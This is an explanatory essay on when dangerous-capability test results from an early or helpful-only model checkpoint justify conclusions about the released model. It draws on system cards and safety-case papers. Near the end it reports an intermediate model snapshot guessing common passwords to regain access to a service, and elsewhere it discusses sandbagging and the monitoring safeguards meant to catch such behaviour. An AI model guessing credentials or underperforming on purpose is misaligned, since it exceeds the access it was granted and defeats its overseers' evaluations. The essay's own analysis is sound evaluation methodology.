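# When dangerous-capability results on one model checkpoint bound another

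## What is a model checkpoint, and which checkpoints are tested?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints partly so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. Each checkpoint is also a working model that people can run and test while training continues.

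The companies that build the most capable models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. They often test one checkpoint and release another. The two usually share a name and most of their training, but it is less clear when a reassuring result on the tested checkpoint puts an upper limit on what the released one can do. The difficulty starts with how developers make these models.

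### From pretraining to the released model

Commercial developers publish little about their training schedules, so the clearest information comes from open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the making of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team released the intermediate checkpoints along with the final ones. The larger models in the family have 32 billion weights.

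Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code. Next comes midtraining, a shorter stage that uses a better-chosen mix of data with more mathematics, code and worked reasoning. A further stage trains the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which has much of the finished system's knowledge but has not yet been trained to work as an assistant.

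Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning it trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and the weights shift towards the better kind. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. For mathematics and code the grader can be a program that checks the answer. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues reported roughly this calendar:

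| Stage | Material or method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | about 44 days |
| Midtraining | two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each | about 1.5 days |
| Long-document training | 100 billion tokens | about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | example answers with written-out reasoning | about 2 days |
| Preference tuning | pairs of better and worse answers | 18 hours of computing, spread over several days |
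| Reinforcement learning | graded attempts | about 5 days |
| Further reinforcement learning, after the first release | graded attempts | 21 days |

The last row is more important than its position in the table suggests. The Olmo team released Olmo 3 Think, continued its best reinforcement-learning run for three more weeks, and released the improved model as Olmo 3.1 Think, so both models are checkpoints of the same training run.

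The order of the stages varies between developers. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same sequence as Olmo's, with a public checkpoint from each major stage. But Apertus 1.5, one of the models examined in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before preference tuning and then through a separate alignment stage at the end. Developers also save checkpoints within stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which continued the training of a small OLMo 2 model, saved one every 1,000 updates in midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, every 500 in preference tuning and every 200 steps in reinforcement learning. A single model can therefore have many checkpoints, and "an earlier checkpoint" might mean one from the day before or one from before post-training began.

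A model's checkpoints form something like a family tree. From the same Olmo 3 base, the team trained one model to reason at length, another to give short direct answers, and a set of research models that went straight to reinforcement learning. There are also branches within a stage. The team ran four versions of supervised fine-tuning in parallel, at different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and after midtraining it merged the weights of its two runs. An earlier checkpoint may therefore be a direct ancestor of the released model, or it may be on a side branch.

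During post-training, developers of commercial models carry out safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. This training is not always a separate final stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its current flagship model, attributes better-behaved output to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. For tests of dangerous capability, developers often want a model that does not refuse, so they make a helpful-only version, which either never had safety training or has had its effects removed. They can branch off before the safety training, do a parallel run without the safety material, or train the refusals away afterwards. With any of these methods, the helpful-only version has different weights from the model that users will get.

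Near the end of development, the developer chooses a release candidate, a checkpoint it plans to ship if the final tests go well. The released model is the checkpoint that users get. It may still change after launch. OpenAI, for example, warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first launched.

One round of testing can involve several kinds of checkpoint. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several checkpoints (which it calls "snapshots") that had been through broad safety training, several helpful-only ones, and the final release candidate.

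### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause severe harm. Some are automated and resemble exams. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used virology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The questions combine text with images and require the model to judge several claims. In the hardest format, an answer counts as correct only if the model picks every correct claim and no incorrect one. Human experts average 22.1% on this test, and Anthropic reported 48.3% for the model.

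An exam of this kind is easy to repeat on one checkpoint after another, but answering questions about virology is quite different from causing harm with a virus. To test the risk more directly, developers run uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a demanding task with the model than without it. In one trial, Anthropic split twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology into two groups, one with the model and the other with only the internet. Each participant had up to 20 hours, over three days, to write a detailed report on a novel biological workflow, and several experts graded the reports independently. The group with the model scored about twice as high.

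Anthropic had decided beforehand that reaching the bar would require a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded at the task. Despite the doubling, the graders broadly judged no plan to be both highly creative and likely to work, and Anthropic concluded that the model did not yet supply the creative leap that the trial was testing for.

Anthropic calls most of its tests rule-out evaluations. A low score is evidence that the model lacks a capability, while a high score means only that the test can no longer provide that evidence. The model had outscored the experts on the virology exam, so the exam could not rule anything out. The argument that the model had not reached the higher level of danger rested mainly on uplift trials and on expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help. These tests are slow and expensive,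 so a developer cannot run them on every checkpoint.

### What a threshold triggers

Developers use test results to help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which their own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In response to the CB-1 finding, it filters conversations in real time, controls who may bypass the filters, rewards people who report workarounds,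 responds rapidly to new ones, and secures the model's weights against theft.

OpenAI also has two levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and that Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. These rules may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

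OpenAI first judged that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, ran further evaluations, and concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, that it had. The finding governed both what the public would receive and how staff could handle the model's checkpoints. Within the company, OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints and restricted access to them, monitored all use of the model with tools, and paused work that did not yet meet the new controls.

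When a developer leaves out stronger safeguards because it concludes that a model falls below a capability threshold, it is very important that the conclusion be true of the checkpoint it releases. The model's exact capability level matters less if those safeguards are already in place, as Anthropic points out.

### Why the tested and released checkpoints differ

Developers can run automated tests on the finished model before releasing it. Anthropic ran its automated weapons-related evaluations for Claude Opus 4.6 on the final version, among others. The human trials and red-teaming take longer, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot.

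The work in the biology trial takes three days, but someone has to recruit the specialists beforehand and graders have to read the reports afterwards, so a trial can easily take several weeks. Training continues in the meantime. On the Olmo 3 schedule, a three-day trial that began on the first day of reinforcement learning would end with about two days of training left and no reports graded. A large company's schedule will differ, but it will have the same kind of mismatch between trial and training times. A company could hold a finished model back for weeks, but doing so would hurt its business.

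Outside testing adds further delay. Government institutes and independent specialists need a checkpoint before release if their findings are to influence the release decision, and they may have it only briefly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, worked with Anthropic on red-teaming Claude Opus 4.6 for a single week. The developer also needs time to act on anything outside testers find, which is another reason to share the model early. A policy like OpenAI's also encourages early testing, because safeguards that apply during development require some idea of the model's capability before development ends.

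If a model refuses to answer a virology question, the test records a failure even if the model knows the answer. A low score is then poor reassurance, since a determined user may find a way past the refusals. Helpful-only versions avoid this problem, but a company that tests one is testing weights it will never release, even if it runs the test on the last day before launch.

Together, these pressures produce situations like this one. In week 1, a developer takes a checkpoint from the middle of reinforcement learning, makes a helpful-only version of it, and gives it to a group of biologists. They do somewhat better with it than without it, and the result falls below the threshold. Meanwhile, the developer continues the reinforcement learning, adds a last round of safety training, and picks a release candidate. In week 6, it ships that model without the safeguards that a result above the threshold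 would have required. No biologist has repeated the trial with the released model, which has had five more weeks of training than the one they tested. Is the week-1 result good enough evidence that the week-6 model is also below the threshold?

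## What must be true for one checkpoint's result to bound another's?

Let A be the week-1 checkpoint and B the released model. The biologists' trial produced a score for A, but the developer wants to know the most that B could do. Simple algebra shows the gap between the two.

A checkpoint's capability on a test is the best performance it can reach when people prompt it, equip it and train it to do its best. Real tests rarely get that much out of a model. The testers may write poor prompts or leave out a useful tool, or the model may refuse some of the questions. The elicitation gap is the amount by which the expected score falls short of capability for reasons like these. Luck matters too, since a different set of questions or participants would have given a somewhat different score. If S is the measured score, C the capability, g the elicitation gap and e the random error, then for checkpoint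 A

S_A = C_A − g_A + e_A

Solving for A's capability and adding the difference between the two checkpoints gives

C_B = S_A + (C_B − C_A) + g_A − e_A

The equation follows from the definitions, but the developer has measured only one term on the right-hand side, S_A. The others are the growth in capability between the checkpoints (C_B − C_A), the capability that the test failed to bring out (g_A), and a correction for luck (−e_A), which is positive if A did worse than it would have on average. Each of these needs its own evidence. To bound the growth, the developer has to know something about the training that came after A. To bound g_A, it has to try hard to get more out of A. Repeated runs and larger samples reduce only the uncertainty due to luck, so even a trial with a thousand biologists wouldn't show how five more weeks of training changed the model's capability.

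### A worked example

Take an invented test that runs from 0 to 1, with the capability threshold at 0.50 and a score of 0.30 for A. The developer seems to have 0.20 of room. It argues that training added at most 0.08 after A, that a better test would have brought out at most 0.07 more, and that bad luck cost A at most 0.05. The highest capability B could have is then

0.30 + 0.08 + 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.50

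which is the threshold itself. Each allowance sounds modest, but together they use up all the room, and the developer can't say that B is below the line. The margin, meaning the largest increase in capability between the checkpoints that would leave the safety conclusion unchanged, was never 0.20. After the allowances for the gap and for luck, it is just under 0.08.

Adding the three allowances together combines three worst cases, which are unlikely to happen at once. A smaller total would be justified if all three were independent random quantities with known spreads, but only luck has anything like a known spread. The other two allowances are judgements about a particular training run and a particular test, and both could easily be too low. Even a developer who is 95% sure of each allowance may be only 85% sure that all three hold, because the three 5% doubts add up if they don't overlap.

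Replacing some of the judgement with measurement helps. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) recommends that testers train a model on human demonstrations of the test tasks and then see how well it does. If A scored 0.34 after such training, and the developer could then argue that only 0.01 of capability remained hidden, the total would fall to 0.48. The method can fail, for instance when there are too few demonstrations or when the model would have done better with a different strategy from the one demonstrated.

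### Which way the inference runs

Whether one checkpoint's result bounds another's depends largely on whether the result is reassuring and which checkpoint came first. The table below assumes that capability never falls as training goes on, which may not be true of real training.

| Result in hand | Conclusion wanted | Effect of steady growth | What else the argument needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early checkpoint reaches the threshold | The released model reaches it too | Supports the conclusion | Evidence that the high score was not luck |
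| An early checkpoint falls below the threshold | The released model falls below it too | Undermines the conclusion | A limit on growth, plus allowances for the gap and luck |
| A late checkpoint falls below the threshold | Earlier checkpoints fall below it too | Supports the conclusion | Allowances for the gap and luck in the late test |
| A helpful-only version falls below the threshold | The released model falls below it too | Does not settle the matter | A limit on what the released model gained that the helpful-only version lacks, plus allowances for the gap and luck |

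An early positive result is the easiest to carry forward. A success shows that the model can do the task, so it sets a lower bound on capability. The elicitation gap doesn't weaken this bound, because a better test could only have shown the model to be more capable. If A had scored 0.60 and luck had contributed at most 0.05, A's capability would be at least 0.55. Given steady growth, B's capability would also be at least 0.55, and the developer could put the stronger safeguards in place without repeating the trial. If training had made the model worse at the task, the developer would end up with safeguards it didn't need, which is usually a much less serious mistake than lacking safeguards it did need.

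To apply an early negative result to B, the developer needs an upper bound, a level that it can argue B's capability does not exceed. Failure is weaker evidence than success, as Clymer and colleagues note, because a model may have an ability without revealing it. Steady growth adds to the difficulty because it implies that B is at least as capable as A, which is a lower bound. The developer therefore has to estimate the growth and defend that estimate, since even a smooth rise can be too large. A rise of 0.02 a week adds 0.10 in five weeks, and the worked example had room for less than 0.08.

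The inference from a late negative result to earlier checkpoints is much stronger. If the last checkpoint scored 0.30, with the same allowances of 0.07 for the gap and 0.05 for luck, its capability was at most 0.42, and under steady growth none of its ancestors exceeded that level. This bound is useful because staff may still be using old checkpoints, and a thief could take them. The argument fails if capability rose and then fell, since an earlier checkpoint might have exceeded 0.42. It also covers only direct ancestors, not checkpoints on side branches.

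Testing a helpful-only version removes refusals from the elicitation gap, but C_B − C_A then compares two branches of training and includes the effect of any training that only one branch received. The difference in training matters more than which checkpoint came first. If the developer made the helpful-only version by training refusals out of the finished model, the process could have damaged some of the model's skills, and the released model might then be slightly more capable than the tested one. If the developer started from an earlier snapshot, as Anthropic did for its biology trial of Claude Opus 4.6, C_B − C_A also includes everything the main branch learned afterwards. The week-1 result has both problems, because A was helpful-only as well as early.

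### Inability arguments in safety cases

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each part. AI researchers have borrowed the format. The kind that matters most here rests on an inability argument, which is an argument that a model could not cause the harm in question even without safeguards. The conclusion that Claude Opus 5 has not reached CB-2 is an inability claim.

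In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) present an inability argument for cyberattacks. They start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down into specific routes to harm. On one route, the model helps a non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They then choose proxy tasks for that route, in which the model searches for a string of text hidden in a target system, and set the scores that separate one skill level from the next. The argument rests on the test results and on claims that the testers tried hard enough and that the model was not deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

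Several of these steps rely on substitution, which is what safety engineers call turning a claim about one object into a claim about another. Goemans and colleagues use it to get from "the model fails these exercises" to "the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities", with a side claim that the exercises are realistic. In their main text, they use "the AI system" for both the tested model and the one the developer will deploy, and make no separate claim that the two are the same. A developer in week 6 would have to add another substitution, from A to B, with a limit on C_B − C_A as the side claim.

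How close the two objects must be also matters. Goemans and colleagues require only that they be similar, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), which influenced the cyber template, requires them to be equivalent. Two checkpoints of one model are obviously similar, but the developer is trying to establish whether they are equivalent in their ability to help with a weapon.

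*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reworks part of the cyber argument using Assurance 2.0, a general method for building safety cases in which every step needs an explicit justification, and acknowledges that the result is still incomplete. The method requires anyone who relies on test evidence to show where it came from, including that the tested object is the one the safety case covers. For finished software, this may require little more than checking version numbers. In week 1, no one can check the tested checkpoint against B because B does not exist yet.

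Clymer and colleagues come closer to the checkpoint problem, because their inability argument includes the claim that a model will remain unable to do the test tasks as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. They mean changes after release, but the same reasoning applies to changes before it. They propose continued monitoring of capability or forecasting it from training compute, and in either case leaving a comfortable margin below the dangerous level. A developer can estimate that margin by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model fails even those, a rough estimate of capability growth is enough, just as it is enough to conclude that GPT-2, a model from 2019, is far from enabling a catastrophe. The approach gets harder as models improve, and Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as weak for very capable systems, which would probably have some of the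 dangerous abilities.

Frequent testing also limits how much capability can grow between tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) suggests testing at regular intervals of general capability, estimated for example from training compute, and adding tests if a new design exceeds the expected trend. The paper proposes this mainly to detect sandbagging, but the same schedule would also reveal sudden growth. The schedule assumes that the models in the series differ only in size and in the compute used to train or run them. Two checkpoints from post-training seldom meet this condition because the data, the training method and the grading may all have changed between them.

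Goemans and colleagues protect against weak testing more simply, by setting the threshold conservatively. This works, but a developer can use the margin only once. If it sets the threshold at 0.50 instead of 0.57 because users may later find better prompts, it can't also count that 0.07 as an allowance for further training.

More recent work treats version changes as normal. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many organisations build products on another company's model, which may change without notice, so they cannot freeze the system they have evidence for. They propose tools that would update the safety case after each round of design or testing. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) accepts that repeating every study after every release would cost too much and would often be unnecessary. It recommends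 that researchers name the exact snapshot they used and give a "justified bridge" if a newer model might change the conclusion. To judge such a bridge, outsiders often need more basic information first. A checklist in *Silent Updates* (2026) includes whether a developer's published safety report names the exact version tested, and whether anyone can match the version on sale to a published evaluation.

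### Measuring growth with a second test

The obvious way to limit growth is to measure it. The developer can't repeat the biology trial on B in time, but it can give A and B the same automated exam. The difference between their exam scores is

S_B − S_A = (C_B − C_A) − (g_B − g_A) + (e_B − e_A)

The difference between the two checkpoints' scores equals the growth in capability only if the elicitation gap stayed the same and chance errors cancelled out. If capability rose by 0.10 while safety training widened the gap by 0.10 through refusals, the scores would match and the developer would see no growth. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to managing reinforcement-learning runs, recommends matched test conditions for comparisons between versions. Matching removes differences in prompts, tools and grading, but not in refusals, because checkpoint A may answer a prompt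 that checkpoint B refuses.

Even a clean measurement of growth on the exam does not measure growth on the trial. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two well-supported steps do not automatically make a well-supported argument. In one of the paper's invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the fake citations in drafts from a legal research tool. Both findings could be true even if a fifth of the final memos omit an important case, because neither study checked for omissions.

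In the checkpoint problem, the two steps would be that A fell below the threshold in the trial and that B scored no higher than A on the exam. To conclude that B would also fall below the threshold, the developer needs evidence that exam scores rise when trial performance improves, at least for models of this kind and scores in this range. Without that evidence, the developer can't rule out that B became much better at guiding a biologist through a three-day task while learning no new facts about viruses.

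Uncertainty also builds up over successive comparisons. If each of five updates adds at most 0.03 to capability, every new version looks much like the last, but the fifth could be 0.15 above the original. Reynolds suggests deciding in advance which changes will trigger a new test. For a series of updates, the trigger should depend on the total change since the last full trial.

### Other domains and equal averages

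Each term in the decomposition is specific to one test, so a limit on growth in virology scores does not limit growth in hacking scores. Three weeks of reinforcement learning on code could raise hacking scores and barely change virology scores. Goemans and colleagues likewise treat cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control as separate risks that need separate safety cases. The sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also divides the inability claim into several capability limits, each with its own evidence.

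Scores on different tests tend to be correlated, so a few scores can help predict the rest. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted new models' benchmark scores from a few known scores and the records of older models. For eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, the median error ranged from 6.0 to 12.4 points with one known score and from 0.5 to 3.7 points with ten. These errors are small enough for many purposes, but half of the predictions miss by more than the median, and an error of 6 points out of 100 would use up most of the margin in the worked example. Two checkpoints of the same model might be easier to predict, since they share most of their training, unless the later training concentrated on one skill.

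Tests within a single domain can also disagree. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks. It measured hazardous knowledge, resistance to repeated attempts to extract harmful help, and the usability of any harmful answers the models gave. These measures correlated only weakly to moderately, from about 0.33 to 0.56, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. If A and B tie on a knowledge exam, B may still give more usable instructions.

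Even on a single test, two checkpoints can have the same average score but different capabilities. If A and B each answer 30 of 100 questions correctly, they may have answered the same 30, or B may have missed ten easy questions that A got right and answered ten that A missed, about the step that defeats most would-be attackers. Reynolds recommends reporting the average size of the changes on individual questions alongside the net change. If scores rise by 0.20 on half the questions and fall by 0.20 on the other half, the net change is zero but the average size of a change is 0.20.

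Reynolds also cites real data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change was 0.0068, while the median for the average size of the change per question was 0.0678, about ten times as large. The experiment changed the prompts, not the models, so it can't show how much two checkpoints typically differ, and some of the change may come from randomness in the models' answers. Still, it shows that an average can stay nearly flat while results on individual questions change much more. A developer that keeps the result for every question can check whether the gains fall on the dangerous steps, which it can't do from the total score.

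## Which checkpoints do developers test, and how do they justify carrying results over?

When a developer carries a result from one checkpoint to another, it usually publishes a sentence or two explaining why. It may argue that the later training changed little, or that the tested version was representative of the final one. Some developers give no reason. Such a short statement has to serve as a limit on C_B − C_A, so the evidence behind it matters.

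### The argument that little changed

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on December 5, 2024. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability evaluations, which it calls preparedness tests, and its external red-teaming on a near-final checkpoint. It ran its other safety tests on the December 5 release.

Readers of the system card noticed that o1 often scored below o1-preview, the version it replaced. The blogger thezvi collected the exchange that followed in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said that some of the results came from an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well, and that the released o1 was better. Someone asked why OpenAI hadn't tested the current version and revised the document. Roon answered that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these reports, and that preparedness tests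 mainly certify that a model is not dangerous rather than showcase its abilities.

thezvi found this unacceptable. OpenAI had published a safety report under o1's name, on the day of o1's release, with dangerous-capability results from a weaker model, and had not made this clear. He sent OpenAI a draft of his post and asked which results came from which version, but got no substantive answer in the two days before he published. His criticism went too far in one respect, since he assumed that the other safety tests also used the earlier checkpoint.

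Roon's reply has some merit, because a certificate only has to establish that a model is below a threshold, and an out-of-date score can be good enough for that if it is far below the threshold. OpenAI had rated o1 low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy, and medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small improvement might well have left all four ratings unchanged.

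But certification requires a stricter test than showcasing does, because a company that understates its model in a safety certificate may leave out safeguards the model needs, while understating it in an advertisement only loses some praise. The purpose Roon described is therefore a reason to test the stronger version. A release decision needs an upper bound on potential risk, as thezvi pointed out, but OpenAI had cautioned that its preparedness results were a lower bound, because better prompting, more training or longer runs could bring out more capability.

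Better instruction-following can also raise a checkpoint's score considerably. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested o1 as an agent and found that, with software tailored to the model, it performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model didn't use its tools correctly, and it did not consider the result a good upper bound. Suppose a checkpoint completes 30 out of 100 tasks and 49 of its 70 failures are spurious. If a later checkpoint follows instructions well enough to complete 24 of those 49 tasks, the score rises from 30 to 54, although the model may have learned nothing new about the subject of the tasks. In the earlier equation, most of the ability behind that increase was already in the first checkpoint's elicitation gap, but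 users of the released model still benefit from it.

OpenAI was clearer about o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The *o3 mini system card* lists a near-final checkpoint and the launched one. OpenAI used the near-final checkpoint for red-teaming and for two persuasion tests involving people, and the launched one for everything else. It said that the launched version had only small post-training improvements on the same base model, and that it had determined the risk recommendations based on the earlier tests remained valid.

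This is a considerable improvement because readers can see which results come from which checkpoint, and only the slow tests, which depend on people, were run on earlier checkpoints. OpenAI was also right to carry over the risk recommendations, which depend on the margin, without claiming that the scores would be identical.

The shared base model is the weaker of the two supporting reasons. It limits what the later model could have learned in pretraining, but reasoning models get much of their performance from the reinforcement learning that follows. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think, for example, also share a base model but are separated by three weeks of reinforcement learning. The argument for o3-mini therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's description of the change as "small", which OpenAI did not quantify. Most of the tests ran on the launched checkpoint, so running the automated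 ones on the near-final checkpoint as well would have given readers at least a rough measure of the change.

### The same weights in a stronger setting

Sometimes the tested and released versions have the same weights and still perform differently. ChatGPT offered GPT-5's main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, in a second setting called gpt-5-thinking-pro, which uses extra computing to work on a question in parallel. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI called its safety results for the ordinary setting "strong proxies" for the pro setting and did not rerun the tests.

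The two have the same training, so the growth term seems to be zero. But parallel computing is a kind of equipment, so whatever it adds belongs in the ordinary test's elicitation gap. A developer that uses that test's result as an upper bound has to allow for this addition.

This omission probably mattered little for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI was already treating gpt-5-thinking as High in that domain as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and had activated the corresponding safeguards. The proxy argument is much riskier for a model that falls just below a threshold and is released without those safeguards.

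xAI, the developer of the Grok models, left a similar gap. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company offers that model in a single-agent mode and in a multi-agent mode, in which several subagents handle a request. It tested refusals of harmful chat requests in both modes but reported dangerous-capability scores for the single-agent mode only. In that mode the model solved 53% of the hacking challenges in CyBench, a public benchmark, and scored 54% on the virology exam that Anthropic also uses. xAI explained why it had skipped the multi-agent mode in a test of honesty: the test's prompts interfere with the subagents' instructions. It offered no such explanation for the capability tests, and a team of subagents may well solve hacking challenges that a single one can't.

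### The highest score from any checkpoint

Anthropic found that snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 had different strengths. Some did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others did better on cyber or autonomy tests. It had seen the same pattern in earlier Claude 4 models. Using one snapshot to represent the model would have understated the model's capabilities in some domain, so Anthropic counted scores from any snapshot. Many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

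In a hypothetical case, a snapshot from the middle of training scores 0.42 on a biology test and 0.25 on a cyber test, while the final snapshot scores 0.36 and 0.33. Under the rule, the developer records the higher score on each test, 0.42 and 0.33, even though neither snapshot achieved both. If the threshold is 0.50 on each test, these scores give the developer a more cautious basis for concluding that the model is below it than the final snapshot's scores alone would.

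The rule is especially useful when the final score is misleadingly low. Late safety training may have added refusals, or the final run may just have been unlucky. An earlier snapshot's higher score is then a warning that the ability may still be there. (Luck can work in the other direction too, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.)

But the highest score covers only the snapshots that were tested. For the automated tests of Opus 4.6, these included the release candidate, so no untested stretch of training remained. The biology uplift trial used only an earlier helpful-only snapshot, so taking the highest score can't account for later training. The rule also can't correct a weakness that every test shares, such as a poor prompt that makes all five snapshots score too low.

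Outside readers also lose information when a developer reports only the highest score. Suppose three successive snapshots of one model score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, while three successive snapshots of another score 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The highest score is 0.40 in both cases, but only the first sequence suggests that more training could raise it. Anthropic considered the trends during training when it made its decision about Opus 4.6. Someone who sees only the top score can't check that judgement or use the trend to estimate how much a few more weeks of training might add.

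Anthropic applied the same rule to the automated chemical and biological tests of Claude Opus 5 and described the highest score across snapshots as an estimate of the model's capability ceiling. It is only an estimate because even the highest score doesn't account for the elicitation gap.

### Checkpoints that Anthropic judged representative

In other tests, Anthropic measured Opus 5's ability to automate AI research on one earlier snapshot, which it assessed to be "representative of the final model". It didn't explain the basis for that assessment, and its account of those tests gives no side-by-side scores for the snapshot and the final model.

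Some results depend on that assessment more than others. Successes like the earlier snapshot's on the automated research tasks carry over easily. The snapshot beat the top human performance thresholds on all but two of those tasks. On one task, it made a piece of low-level code run about 449 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human work.

The snapshot fell short on two tasks. Its error on a forecasting task was 5.68, and it needed to be below 5.3. On a task that involved writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, it passed 80.91% of the complex tests and needed to pass 90%. A modest amount of further training could have closed either gap, so these are the results for which it matters how representative the snapshot was.

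Anthropic no longer relies on these tasks because recent models have beaten so many of them. It concluded that Opus 5 falls below the threshold for automated AI research mainly because staff used the model extensively before release and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, particularly the senior ones. Anthropic also saw no sign that AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress.

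Staff impressions of a model also depend on which checkpoint they used. During internal use, an intermediate snapshot of Opus 5 tried to get back into a service by guessing common passwords after an accidental logout. So at least some internal use involved unfinished versions, and impressions formed on those versions could understate the final model's capabilities. Anthropic's argument can tolerate some understatement, because if a model really is far from replacing a whole research staff, a few weeks of extra training probably won't bring it there.

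Anthropic tested its cyber safeguards on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 and justified carrying the results over by reasoning that the safeguards generally work equivalently across snapshots. The safeguards have two stages. A probe first reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and passes suspicious traffic to a separate classifier model, which helps decide whether to block it. Further training of Opus 5 doesn't alter the classifier, so this stage plausibly works equally well on a later snapshot. It is less obvious that the probe does, because training changes the activations it reads. Anthropic could check by running the same traffic through both snapshots and comparing what the probe flags.

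The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Anthropic reported that the model completed an attack on a simulated business network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, it got as far as step 22 of 23. On an industrial control system, its best attempts captured 3 of 5 flags, the hidden markers that record progress.

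Based particularly on the first range, the institute judged that Opus 5 could attack small business networks with weak security once it was inside them. That finding applies to the released model about as safely as any result from an early checkpoint can. The failure on the second range puts almost no limit on what the released model could do, because the early checkpoint was one step from the end and a very small improvement could have let the released model finish. The institute also noted that a larger computing budget would probably improve performance. It drew no strong conclusion from the limited progress on the industrial system.

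### The protein-design trial

Anthropic relied much more heavily on an early checkpoint when it argued that Opus 5 had not reached CB-2, the higher of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Part of the argument compared Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. If Mythos 5 is below CB-2 and Opus 5 is weaker at the relevant work, then Opus 5 is also below CB-2.

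Opus 5 looked no weaker than Mythos 5 on the automated tests. It scored 0.59 on the virology exam, against 0.56 for Mythos 5, and was modestly better at predicting the properties of RNA sequences and designing new ones. Both models beat most of the human specialists who had tried the RNA task. Anthropic did not run uplift trials or expert red-teaming for Opus 5, on the grounds that the model did not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5, so the evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger had to come from other sources.

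Some of the evidence came from a small set of experiments in which a model had to plan and run a protein-design campaign by itself, with 24 hours and a budget of $10,000. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, a protein that regulates muscle, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11. Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two runs, at different effort settings. In one, it stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered no designs and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic found that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work, and cited these runs as evidence that it would be less useful than Mythos 5 for open-ended research.

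Three runs are a very small sample. A model that completes half of its campaigns will fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. If the two models are equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeds, there is a one-in-three chance that the success is Mythos 5's. The runs do provide more information than the success count alone, because both failures had the same cause and the use of two effort settings makes it harder to blame one bad setting. They are fairly convincing evidence that the early snapshot tended to check too much, but much weaker evidence of how often this would ruin a campaign.

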